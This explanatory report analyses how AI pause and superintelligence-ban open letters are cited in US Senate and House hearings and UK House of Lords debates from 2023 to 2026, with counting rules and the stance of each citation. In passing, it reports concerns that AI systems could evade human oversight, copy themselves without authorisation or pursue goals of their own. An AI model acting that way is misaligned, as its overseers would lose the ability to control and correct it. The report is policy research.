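# Citations of AI pause and superintelligence-ban statements in official documents, 2023 to 2026

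## The statements, the records and what counts as a citation

AI pause and superintelligence-ban statements are open letters and short declarations that ask companies or governments to stop developing the most powerful AI systems, either for a fixed period or until certain conditions are met. The first to attract wide attention appeared in March 2023, the month OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Since then, legislators, ministers, witnesses and officials have referred to these statements in hearings, debates, bills and reports. These references are dated, public evidence of contact between a campaign and a government, but the value of that evidence varies widely. Several statements with different demands share many signatories, and a letter can enter an official record with almost nobody's agreement.

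### The two statements that ask for a halt

The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023. Its sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The letter calls on all AI labs to immediately stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and should cover every key developer. If the labs cannot arrange a pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". A legislator who cites the letter in support of a statutory moratorium is therefore relying on its fallback proposal. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

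According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The page also corrects two common misreadings, that the letter asks for an end to AI research in general and that it asks companies to withdraw products already on the market. The Institute suggests defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by a limit on the computation used in a training run, but gives no figure. Developers have long since trained systems far beyond GPT-4, so a speaker who cites the letter in 2026 can invoke its general idea but hardly its literal demand. The letter also asks for new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated content, outside audits and liability for harm, and a member may well cite it for one of those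 with no interest in a pause.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October 2025. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs* (Nolan, 2025) reported its launch in *Fortune* that day. The statement's single operative sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". It does not specify who should impose the prohibition, an end date or a test for either condition. It also does not define superintelligence, though an introductory note describes systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

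Russell, who signed the superintelligence statement, disputes the word "ban". In the Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), he calls the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. This report still groups it with the pause letter as a call for a halt, because it asks developers not to build superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

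Sources differ on the number of signatures. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 on launch day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000. In July 2026 the statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Institute's main website gives 134,015. Neither site explains the difference, so two official documents could quote their sources accurately and still give very different totals.

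### The extinction statement and the Red Lines call

Two other statements often appear in the same sentence as these. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published one of them, the *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement), on 30 May 2023. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no measures, so a government could agree with it and then fund safety research, license developers or do nothing for the moment.

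That openness helps explain who signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) observed that the March pause letter lacked executives from the major AI companies and "went significantly further" in its demand. A speaker who confuses the two statements can lead an audience to believe that the heads of the leading labs asked for a pause in 2023.

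The Red Lines call is closer to a ban, but its red lines are prohibitions on particular uses or behaviours of AI. The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025, according to the campaign's press release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign endorses no specific red lines and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them. Its ten examples include AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance and systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. None of the ten mentions superintelligence, and none would stop companies from training larger models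 as such. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations support the call.

Pooling all four statements therefore inflates any count of pause or ban citations. If a parliamentary briefing lists all four, the pooled count rises by four, although only two of them call for a pause or ban. The error grows if officials find the milder statements easier to quote, which seems likely because a minister can share a concern about extinction without changing policy. A total for pause or ban citations should include only the pause letter and the Superintelligence Statement, with the other two in separate columns.

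Newer campaigns are also hard to classify. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by online video creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. A slowdown is neither a six-month pause nor a prohibition, so references to the petition belong in neither total.

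### What different records commit anyone to

The same words about a letter carry more weight in a statute than in a witness's written evidence, mostly because more people have to agree on a statute's wording.

| Record | Who has to agree to the text | Whom the text commits |
|---|---|---|
| Witness's submission | The witness, and a committee willing to publish it | The witness |
| Member's speech | The member | The member |
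| Minister's reply | The minister, usually with the department's officials | The government of the day |
| Committee report | Normally a majority of the committee | The committee, though not the whole chamber |
| Findings of a bill | The sponsors at first; a majority once a chamber passes the bill | The sponsors, then the chamber |
| Enacted law | Majorities in the legislature, with the head of state's assent where the constitution requires it | Everyone to whom the law applies |

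Almost anyone can get a letter into a hearing record. A witness can attach one to written testimony. In the United States Congress, a committee member can also ask for unanimous consent to add a document, and colleagues seldom object. British select committees, the cross-party groups that examine government departments, take written evidence from the public and publish much of it. If the pause letter appears among such papers, that shows that one person wanted it there, but not that any member read it.

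In a parliamentary system, a member may name the letter in a question while the minister answers with a general account of government policy. The citation then counts as the member's, and the reply is evidence of how the government responded. Congress has no exact equivalent because cabinet secretaries do not sit in it. The closest is testimony by an executive-branch official.

A bill's findings, the opening part that sets out the facts and reasons behind it, often carry less weight than the phrase "Congress finds" suggests. One member can introduce a bill in Congress, and most bills never reach a vote. Until a chamber passes the bill, a finding that cites the Superintelligence Statement has less official backing than a committee report. Findings impose no duties even after enactment, though courts may consult them to determine a law's purpose. The strongest form of adoption would be an operative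 clause that enacts a statement's demand, though such a clause might well not mention the statement.

Some records are hard to place in this order. Analysts at a parliamentary research service write briefings for members, who don't vote on them, so the briefings reflect expertise but no political commitment. A United Nations report written by secretariat staff likewise reflects no political commitment by member states, unlike a resolution they adopt.

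### Named and unnamed citations, and their stance

A named citation gives a statement's title or the organisation behind it. An unnamed citation identifies the statement only by its signatories, date, wording or demand. Journalists and politicians both use unnamed citations. In its report on the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times described the pause letter as a March letter from "Elon Musk and numerous others working in the field", without giving its title or sponsor. A similar description in a member's speech also counts as a citation, though a search for the Institute's name will miss it.

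A reference to the Future of Life Institute counts as a citation of a particular statement only if something else, such as the demand or the context of the debate, identifies which statement is meant. The Institute has published open letters since 2015, and *FLI Open Letters* shows 34,378 signatures on the Institute's letter about autonomous weapons, more than the pause letter has. "The Institute's letter with over thirty thousand signatures" could therefore mean either.

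References that do not name a statement can be hard to identify. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, signed the extinction statement, the Red Lines call and the Superintelligence Statement, so "the letter that Hinton signed" fits three of the four. Lists of signatories were also unreliable in the pause letter's first days. The letter circulated on social media before its planned release, and the Institute acknowledged that people had maliciously added false names. Dates can also mislead, because the Institute's website now dates the Superintelligence Statement to 22 September 2025, a month before its launch and the day Ressa announced the Red Lines call. The count excludes references where neither the wording nor the surrounding debate shows which statement the speaker meant.

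Each citation also has a stance. A speaker endorses a statement by supporting its demand, reports it by describing it without taking a side, and rejects it by arguing against the demand. For the pause letter and the Superintelligence Statement, the stance concerns the halt itself. A minister who says that the signatories are right to worry but that a pause would be unworkable has therefore rejected the letter. Such a reply is easy to miscount as support because campaigners usually quote only the sympathetic half.

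### Three uses of a source

Stance records what speakers say about a statement. How they used the statement is a separate matter, usually described in terms taken from research on how policymakers use social science. In a 1979 paper, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, the sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished seven meanings of "using" research. Later writers reduced them to three. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) credits Weiss's 1979 paper and her later work with a division into instrumental, conceptual and tactical use. Tactical use is also called symbolic use, as the William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) notes.

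Instrumental use means that a source directly shapes a decision. In a hypothetical case, a committee that cannot agree on the length of a moratorium reads the pause letter and writes six months into its draft. Instrumental use corresponds to Weiss's problem-solving model, and Weiss thought it uncommon. Studies sometimes had a direct effect, but usually on "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions".

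In conceptual use, a source changes how policymakers understand a problem without settling any particular decision. For example, a member who has treated AI purely as a question of jobs might read the Superintelligence Statement and start asking witnesses whether people could lose control of superintelligent systems, even though no vote changes. Weiss called this process enlightenment and considered it the main way social research reaches policy, though she warned that it spreads wrong ideas as easily as sound ones.

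Symbolic use means citing a source to support a position one already holds. A senator who introduced a licensing bill long before the pause letter and now quotes the letter to defend the bill is using it symbolically. Weiss argued that such use has some value because research that finds "ready-made partisans" to fight for it is more likely to affect the outcome, even when it persuades nobody new.

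The categories don't fit open letters exactly, because open letters are signed demands, not studies. Weiss's interactive model makes them easier to apply, because it treats researchers as one group among the journalists, officials and interest groups trying to make sense of a problem. A greater difficulty is that the committee, the member and the senator in these examples could all leave the same sentence in a transcript. Readers can seldom tell from a citation's wording how it was used, so they need other evidence.

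### The counting rule

Each statement that a speaker or document cites counts once per record, however often it is mentioned. A senator who mentions the pause letter four times in a hearing adds one citation. A witness who mentions it in the same hearing adds a second, and if the senator also mentions the Superintelligence Statement, that adds a third. If the senator mentions the letter again in a floor speech a month later, that counts as a new citation because the speech is a separate record.

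A citation must refer to a statement, so general discussion of AI risk or of a moratorium does not count. The moratorium exclusion is important in the United States, where "AI moratorium" in 2025 often meant a proposed freeze on state AI laws, which would have loosened the rules on developers. Signing a statement does not count either. Congressman Ted Lieu signed the extinction statement, and the British peers Tim Clement-Jones and Beeban Kidron signed the Red Lines call, but each adds a citation only by referring to a statement on the record.

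## Hearings and floor speeches in the United States Congress

Senators and witnesses cited the pause letter at least three times in Senate hearings in 2023. None of the three speakers gave the letter's title or named the Future of Life Institute, and all three dismissed a pause. The table lists their remarks, along with four similar ones that don't meet the counting rule.

| Date and committee | Speaker | What the speaker did | Citation of the pause letter? |
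|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023, House Armed Services subcommittee | General Paul Nakasone, witness | Warned against pausing AI development | No, on the words reported |
| 19 April 2023, Senate Armed Services subcommittee | Senator Mike Rounds | Asked three witnesses about a letter calling for a pause | Yes, rejecting it |
| 19 April 2023, same hearing | Shyam Sankar, witness | Asked what six months would change | Yes, rejecting it |
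| 16 May 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Senator Cory Booker | Predicted that nobody would pause | No, on the words reported |
| 16 May 2023, same hearing | Senator Richard Blumenthal | Entered an Institute memorandum into the record | No, because a memorandum is not the letter |
| 25 July 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Senator Richard Blumenthal | Said that the pause some experts wanted would not happen | Yes, rejecting it |
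| 25 June 2025, House China committee | Mark Beall, witness | Described warnings from Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners | No, because the description fits several statements |

All of these remarks come from committee hearings, so they do not show how often members mention the statements in floor speeches. Floor speeches appear in the Congressional Record, the daily report of proceedings in both chambers, which can also include written remarks that nobody delivered. The latest hearing in the table took place four months before the Superintelligence Statement was launched, so none of the seven passages can show how Congress has received it.

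### How a question about the letter produced three rejections

On 30 March 2023, eight days after the date on the pause letter, General Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, told a House subcommittee that the United States had to keep improving its AI capabilities. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that he also warned about the effects of a pause. The reporter connected this warning to the Institute's letter, but quoted nothing from Nakasone that refers to a letter.

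Rounds clearly referred to the pause letter on 19 April 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee on how AI could improve military operations. Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, was the subcommittee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The committee's official transcript, *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023), records him telling the witnesses that some "fairly well-respected AI experts and industry leaders" had recently signed "a letter calling for a pause in AI development". The date, the signatories and the demand all fit the pause letter, and the extinction statement did not yet exist.

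Before questioning the witnesses, Rounds said that the greater risk was to pause while near-peer competitors leapt ahead. He asked whether anyone could expect those competitors to take a break, and what would happen if the United States slowed down while the rest of the world carried on. He did not ask whether the signatories' fears were justified. His remarks misstated the proposal in two ways. The letter calls for every lab to stop, but his second question assumed that only American labs would. He also described a pause in AI development generally, which is one of the misreadings that the Institute's FAQ page corrects.

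All three witnesses rejected the idea. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, thought it "close to impossible" to broker a verifiable international pause and doubted that democracies would use the time well. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity company Shift5, called a pause impracticable and said that adversaries would continue regardless. Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, asked "what is going to be different in five months and 29 days" apart from a lost advantage. Rounds had not said how long the proposed pause would last, so Sankar evidently knew the letter's six-month term, and his remark counts as a second citation. Matheny and Lospinoso did not refer to the letter, so their answers are not counted. Including them would raise the number of citations in this exchange from two to four.

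An exchange like this is useful to a senator who already opposes a pause. It puts three expert rejections on the record, and colleagues can later quote Matheny without mentioning how Rounds framed the question. This is close to symbolic use, except that Rounds cited the letter to argue against it.

The panel's unanimity was also partly due to who was invited. The subcommittee had asked the witnesses to explain how the Department of Defense could adopt AI faster, and Sankar had opened by urging the department to spend at least 5 percent of its budget on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries". Nobody on the panel argued the signatories' case. Matheny's objection still deserves weight, because the letter itself calls for a pause to be verifiable.

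Matheny recommended a licensing regime for large models and wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it powers over private industry, to make companies report large training runs. He also proposed licensing exports of some chips only if they could be throttled remotely. A government would probably need much the same tools to enforce a pause.

Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, then asked the witnesses what kept them up at night. Matheny named new cyberweapons and bioweapons built with AI models stolen from the United States, and said that the "strongest argument for a pause" was that American labs needed time to fix their own security. The transcript notes technical problems at that point. When the hearing resumed, the chairman, Joe Manchin, asked about data management. Schmitt later told Matheny, "There is not going to be a pause."

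Earlier, Manchin had asked the witnesses to send ideas within 30 to 60 days for legislation on guardrails in general. Rounds made no similar request about the letter and went straight on to autonomous weapons.

### A signatory testifies, and the Institute enters the record

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 16 May 2023. Marcus had joined the call for a six-month pause (Fortune, 2023). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, a monitoring agency with power to recall products, and money for safety research. All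 three would let labs keep training larger models, so his answer shows why signing a pause statement should be distinguished from citing one.

The letter's demand would have constrained Altman's company most directly. He proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. That arguably comes closer to stopping a developer than anything in Marcus's answer, even though Marcus had signed the letter and Altman had not.

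CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* illustrated the senators' mood by quoting Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, who said that there would be no pause and "no enforcement body to enforce a pause". The article described the March letter just before this, so readers will naturally take his words as a reply to it. But the quoted words mention only a pause, so on their own they don't count as a citation of the letter. Booker thought that nobody could enforce a pause, whereas Rounds thought that one would be dangerous. The letter's fallback, a government moratorium, would need the kind of enforcement body that Booker said was missing, and Congress has the power to create one.

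Human extinction came up at the hearing. Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman replied that it was "significant harm to the world". The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement two weeks later, so the statement cannot have prompted the exchange.

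The transcript of the spoken hearing fills only the first 56 pages of the official volume, and the last attachment begins on page 1,481. One report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, takes up more than 1,200 pages. A search term found in this volume could easily come from an attachment that no senator read.

A witness could have cited the pause letter in any of the documents submitted for the record without mentioning it aloud at the hearing. Each witness supplied a prepared statement, and Marcus told senators that he had attached two papers on how chatbots change people's opinions. Four senators sent written questions, and the witnesses' replies run to about 80 pages, most of which are an attachment from Altman.

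Blumenthal also entered ten documents from outside groups and individuals into the subcommittee's official record, including a three-page memorandum from the Future of Life Institute dated the day before the hearing. Entering the memorandum does not prove that he agreed with the Institute, since he also entered letters from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and from the AI developer Stability AI. If the memorandum mentions the pause letter, the citation should be attributed to the Institute as the memorandum's author. Another of the ten documents, a letter from the engineers' association IEEE-USA, is dated six days after the hearing, so groups could still submit documents for the record after the event.

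Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a rush transcript on the day of the hearing and advised readers to check quotations against the video. The official volume did not appear until 2024. A count based on official volumes will therefore run months behind, but rush transcripts contain errors and usually omit the attachments.

### Two signatories at the July 2023 hearing

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023 alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), Blumenthal said at the hearing that "some of the experts have written that we should pause AI development" and that he did not think a pause would happen. He compared the moment to a gold rush with very few law enforcers.

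This counts as a citation because the word "written" refers to a document, two of whose signatories were sitting in front of Blumenthal. He is very unlikely to have meant the extinction statement, which does not ask for a pause.

Blumenthal's objection is hard to answer with evidence because he simply predicted that a pause would not happen. He did not say that a pause would be harmful or that the danger was small, and at the same series of hearings he suggested that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. A supporter of the letter could answer Rounds with a plan for verification or a sign that China would agree to stop. To answer Blumenthal, the supporter would have to show that enough people in power wanted a pause. Blumenthal had a part in that decision himself, having opened the May hearing by saying that the series was meant to write the rules for AI. His forecast therefore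 counts as a rejection for the same reason as a minister's verdict that a pause is unworkable.

### Superintelligence without a statement, June 2025

At a hearing on 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party discussed superintelligence and loss of control at length, but no speaker cited any of the statements. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is useful mainly for comparison. The pause letter and the extinction statement had already been published, while the Red Lines call and the Superintelligence Statement were still months away.

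Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, came closest to a citation. He told members that the United States was in a commercial and military race with China and also in a race towards superintelligence that set "humanity against time". He said Nobel laureates in physics and Turing Award winners were warning that people might lose control of very advanced systems. The description fits Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. Both had signed the extinction statement, but they had also given the same warning in interviews and speeches, so Beall's remark cannot be tied to a particular text.

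Beall recommended a classified government programme to measure the risk of losing control, and a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, but he did not ask for a halt. The same morning, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told him his testimony made clear that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. She asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Her time ran out, so she requested written answers. Their exchange did not involve an open letter.

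Other members drew very different conclusions from the same prospect. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would likely emerge as the superpower of the century, and wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and argued that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe". The Superintelligence Statement sets a similar condition, but on development rather than release. Krishnamoorthi spoke four months before the Statement's launch, so it could not have influenced his remarks. Because he already held this view, repeating it now would be little evidence of the Statement's influence.

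The transcript also contains several traps for a keyword search:

- **"Moratorium"** refers to the proposed freeze on state AI laws. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked the witnesses how it would affect competition with China.
- **"Red line"** comes up when Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asks what China must not be allowed to do. Beall answered that the danger would start once AI systems could build their own successors. The Red Lines call did not yet exist.

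In April 2023, Rounds referred to a letter but asked only about the remedy it proposed, whereas in June 2025 members spent much of a morning discussing the danger itself. The contrast shows that the number of citations in a hearing is a poor guide to how seriously members took the risk. It doesn't prove a trend in Congress, because the hearings had different subjects and witnesses.

### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

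Leach's paper, published in March 2026, covers all six hearings in the subcommittee's 2023–2024 series, including those of May and July 2023. The series included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony, most about three lines long, by theme to find shared assumptions about AI and ask who benefited from them. Leach drew on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who studied how power can shape what people take their own interests to be, and on Langdon Winner, who argued that early choices about a technology become hard to reverse.

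Three ideas recurred: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with national values. In Leach's account, industry witnesses introduced these ideas and senators adopted them, often without the witnesses' caveats. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Booker used the same image. Rijul Gupta, who ran the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven rules. Alternatives to the light regulation companies preferred came to seem impossible or, in Leach's words, "anti-American".

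Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the paper's own list of witnesses supports a weaker claim. It classifies eight of the 21 as purely in the industry and another five as having a partial or former connection, for a total of 13, or 62 percent. Elsewhere the paper gives the industry's share as ten of sixteen participants, which is almost the same proportion but conflicts with the total of 21. An industry connection is also little indication of a witness's position on a pause. Marcus and Bengio are among those with a partial connection, but both had signed a letter asking the industry to stop training its largest models.

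Leach treats language models as machines that predict and copy without understanding, regards much talk of human-level AI as hype, and shows little sympathy for the pause campaign. In a footnote, Leach identifies Bengio and Russell as signatories, then remarks that the Future of Life Institute "has its own limitations" and directs readers to a report about the institute's funding.

The study provides limited evidence about citations. Leach coded themes, so the paper quotes examples but does not count mentions of the letter. It covers only one subcommittee, which excludes Rounds's exchange, and stops before 2025. It also attributes a remark by Dally to the first hearing, but its witness list puts him in the third, so its quotations need checking before being counted.

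Leach's main claim about the pause is that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss it, and that neither he nor Altman would consider regulation that slowed AI development or limited the companies' power. The explanation for Blumenthal's dismissal is plausible, since he offered no other reason. The claim about regulation is hard to reconcile with the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the May hearing. Altman agreed that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its licence, and Blumenthal said that some risks were extreme enough to justify restricting AI or banning particular uses. Even Blumenthal's gold-rush comparison, in which he complained about missing law enforcers, reads more naturally as a case for regulation than as resignation. Leach's account treats his rejection of a pause as a rejection of regulation, although he was still trying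 to write rules for the companies.

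## Debates and questions in the British and other parliaments

In January 2026, the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, held two short debates on advanced AI. Five peers cited the four statements a total of seven times, but only two of those citations were of a statement that asks for a halt. In each debate, one peer put a question to the government, others spoke for a few minutes each, and a minister replied. Neither debate ended in a vote.

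| Date | Peer | Statement cited | How the peer identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lord Fairfax of Cameron, Conservative | Extinction statement | By its wording |
| 8 January | Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, Conservative | Extinction statement | By its full wording and two signatories |
| 8 January | Lord Goldsmith | Pause letter | By two signatories and a quotation |
| 8 January | Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, Labour | Extinction statement | By three signatories and its subject |
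| 8 January | Lord Clement-Jones, Liberal Democrat | Red Lines call | By name |
| 29 January | Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, non-affiliated | Superintelligence Statement | By its number of signatories and its demand |
| 29 January | Lord Clement-Jones | Red Lines call | By name |

In the 2023 Senate hearings, speakers brought up the pause letter to dismiss it. In the Lords, however, the five peers who cited statements all did so with approval. Several other peers opposed a moratorium without mentioning a statement, so a count of citations captures only one side of the Lords debate.

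### Three statements in one debate, 8 January 2026

Fairfax opened the first debate by asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". In his question, he quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who had warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He told peers that this warning followed one from Nobel laureates, leading scientists and the heads of AI companies. He then quoted the main clause of the extinction statement without giving its title, and added that the risk should be *the* global priority rather than *a* global priority. The transcript is on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes Hansard, the official record of debates.

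Fairfax went on to ask the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. The extinction statement he had quoted, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, proposes none of these measures.

Goldsmith quoted the extinction statement in full. He said that hundreds of experts, including Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, had "recently" signed it, though it was more than two and a half years old. He then turned to the pause letter, which he described as "a separate letter signed by Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak", the co-founder of Apple, and quoted its warning that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence could pose profound risks. He kept the two texts and their signatories separate, so he did not imply that Altman had asked for a pause.

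He summarised the pause letter more loosely, saying that its signatories wanted to hold back the next generation of AI systems "until we know more", when they had asked for a pause of at least six months. He also gave no date, and that generation of systems was already in use when he spoke.

Goldsmith wanted the government to join the British parliamentarians who had called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence "unless and until we know how it can be controlled". He cited the letter's demand for a pause with approval but did not quite endorse it, since he did not ask for a pause himself. The prohibition resembles the one in the Superintelligence Statement, but this does not count as a citation of that statement because he attributed the prohibition to parliamentarians, many of whom had joined a British campaign with its own list of demands.

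Ritchie referred to a statement about extinction risk signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and noted that others had already mentioned it that day. She used it to ask for an update on regulation and accountability, a much milder request than Fairfax's.

Clement-Jones introduced himself as "a signatory to the AI Red Lines initiative", which counts as a citation of the Red Lines call. Baroness Kidron, another signatory, spoke about Britain's dependence on American technology companies such as the defence contractor Palantir but did not mention the call.

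The other speakers had different concerns. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained that stalled regulation was unsettling businesses. Baroness Bennett, a Green, was sceptical about human-level AI and spoke about the fragility of power and data networks. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservative opposition, wanted an internationally agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human ability across most tasks) and mentioned that the House of Lords Library had needed to include one in its briefing. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher (a member of no party), said she could "discard some of my quotes" because peers had heard them already. She did not say which ones, but if any came from a statement, the total would have been higher had she spoken earlier.

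### The Superintelligence Statement in a debate on a moratorium, 29 January 2026

Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to propose "an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI". The Superintelligence Statement had made much the same demand three months earlier, but Hunt did not cite it in his opening speech, according to the transcript from Parallel Parliament (2026).

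Hunt cited people and institutions that a minister would find harder to dismiss. He quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic on the "almost unimaginable power" that humanity was about to receive, and the government's own AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, on the possibility of an irreversible loss of control. He told peers that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said at Davos the previous week that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records that Hunt had used the MI5 warning and the institute's findings at question time earlier that week to urge ministers to talk to other countries.

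Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, was the only speaker in the debate to cite the Superintelligence Statement. She said that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 members of civil society had signed a statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until there was "scientific and public consensus". She named neither the statement nor the Future of Life Institute, but the demand and its two conditions make clear which text she meant. "Public consensus" overstates the second condition, which is strong public buy-in.

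Her larger figure is consistent with the total of 134,015 on the Institute's main website, but not with the total on the statement's own site, which had reached only 71,390 six months after she spoke. She endorsed the demand and urged the minister to lead international efforts to prohibit superintelligence.

Clement-Jones cited the Red Lines call by its full name and correctly said that more than 300 prominent figures had launched it at the United Nations General Assembly. But he wrongly said its signatories wanted red lines that included "prohibiting superintelligence development" until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. Those conditions are almost word for word those in the Superintelligence Statement. The Red Lines call endorses no specific limits, and none of its examples mentions superintelligence.

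This reference counts once, as a citation of the Red Lines call, because Clement-Jones had signed the call and was plainly referring to it. But the mistake could spread. A reader of Hansard would conclude that the former heads of state who supported the call had asked for a ban on superintelligence, and a later speaker could repeat the claim, citing Hansard. A keyword search for "strong public buy-in" would also find the passage and could add a false citation to the Superintelligence Statement's total.

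Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, said that Musk and several leaders of top AI companies had issued clear warnings. Musk signed the pause letter and the company leaders signed the extinction statement, but all of them have also warned about AI in interviews. Strasburger did not name a particular text, so his remark does not count as a citation.

### Objections to a moratorium, and the treaties its supporters cited

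Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher and engineer, told the House that a moratorium "would be unenforceable". He had reached that view after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, but he did not explain why enforcement would fail. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on rules for general-purpose AI. The consultation would consider whether to make companies allow safety testing of their models, which they currently do by voluntary agreement.

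Lord Patel, also a crossbencher, agreed that moratoriums do not work. He was more concerned about what would be lost in a halt, such as research into how proteins cause or prevent disease. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but unachievable in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president. Unlike Tarassenko's objection, hers depends on who is US president.

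Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservative opposition, made the fullest case against a moratorium. He pointed out that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though they require enriched uranium, huge plants and the resources of a state, all of which other countries can watch for. He argued that superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a rogue state or a group like al-Qaeda could build it undetected, and that whoever built it first would probably take everything. He therefore feared a "one-sided moratorium" more than the dangers of Western development, and wanted heavy investment in testing and in kill switches that Britain could offer to the world.

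Part of this argument is about one country pausing alone, but Hunt had asked about an international moratorium. Senator Rounds had made the same substitution in 2023, when he asked what would happen if only the United States slowed down. Markham's point about concealment is more serious, because an international agreement would also fail if a signatory could cheat undetected.

Three weeks earlier, Goldsmith had given peers a reason to doubt that point. He said the most advanced AI systems depend on state-of-the-art chips, the few lithography machines that can make them, and massive data centres, all of which governments could monitor. Al-Qaeda could not plausibly build superintelligence while that remains true, but if developers learn to do the same work with far less hardware, Markham's fear becomes more realistic with every year that a moratorium lasts. Neither peer offered evidence on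 how much hardware superintelligence would need.

They also disagreed about what a country would gain by building superintelligence first. It would win the race Markham described only if it could control the system. Clement-Jones argued that nobody has a method for containing systems smarter than people, in which case the first builder might gain nothing. Markham accepted that such systems could pursue goals of their own, but still treated coming second as the worse outcome.

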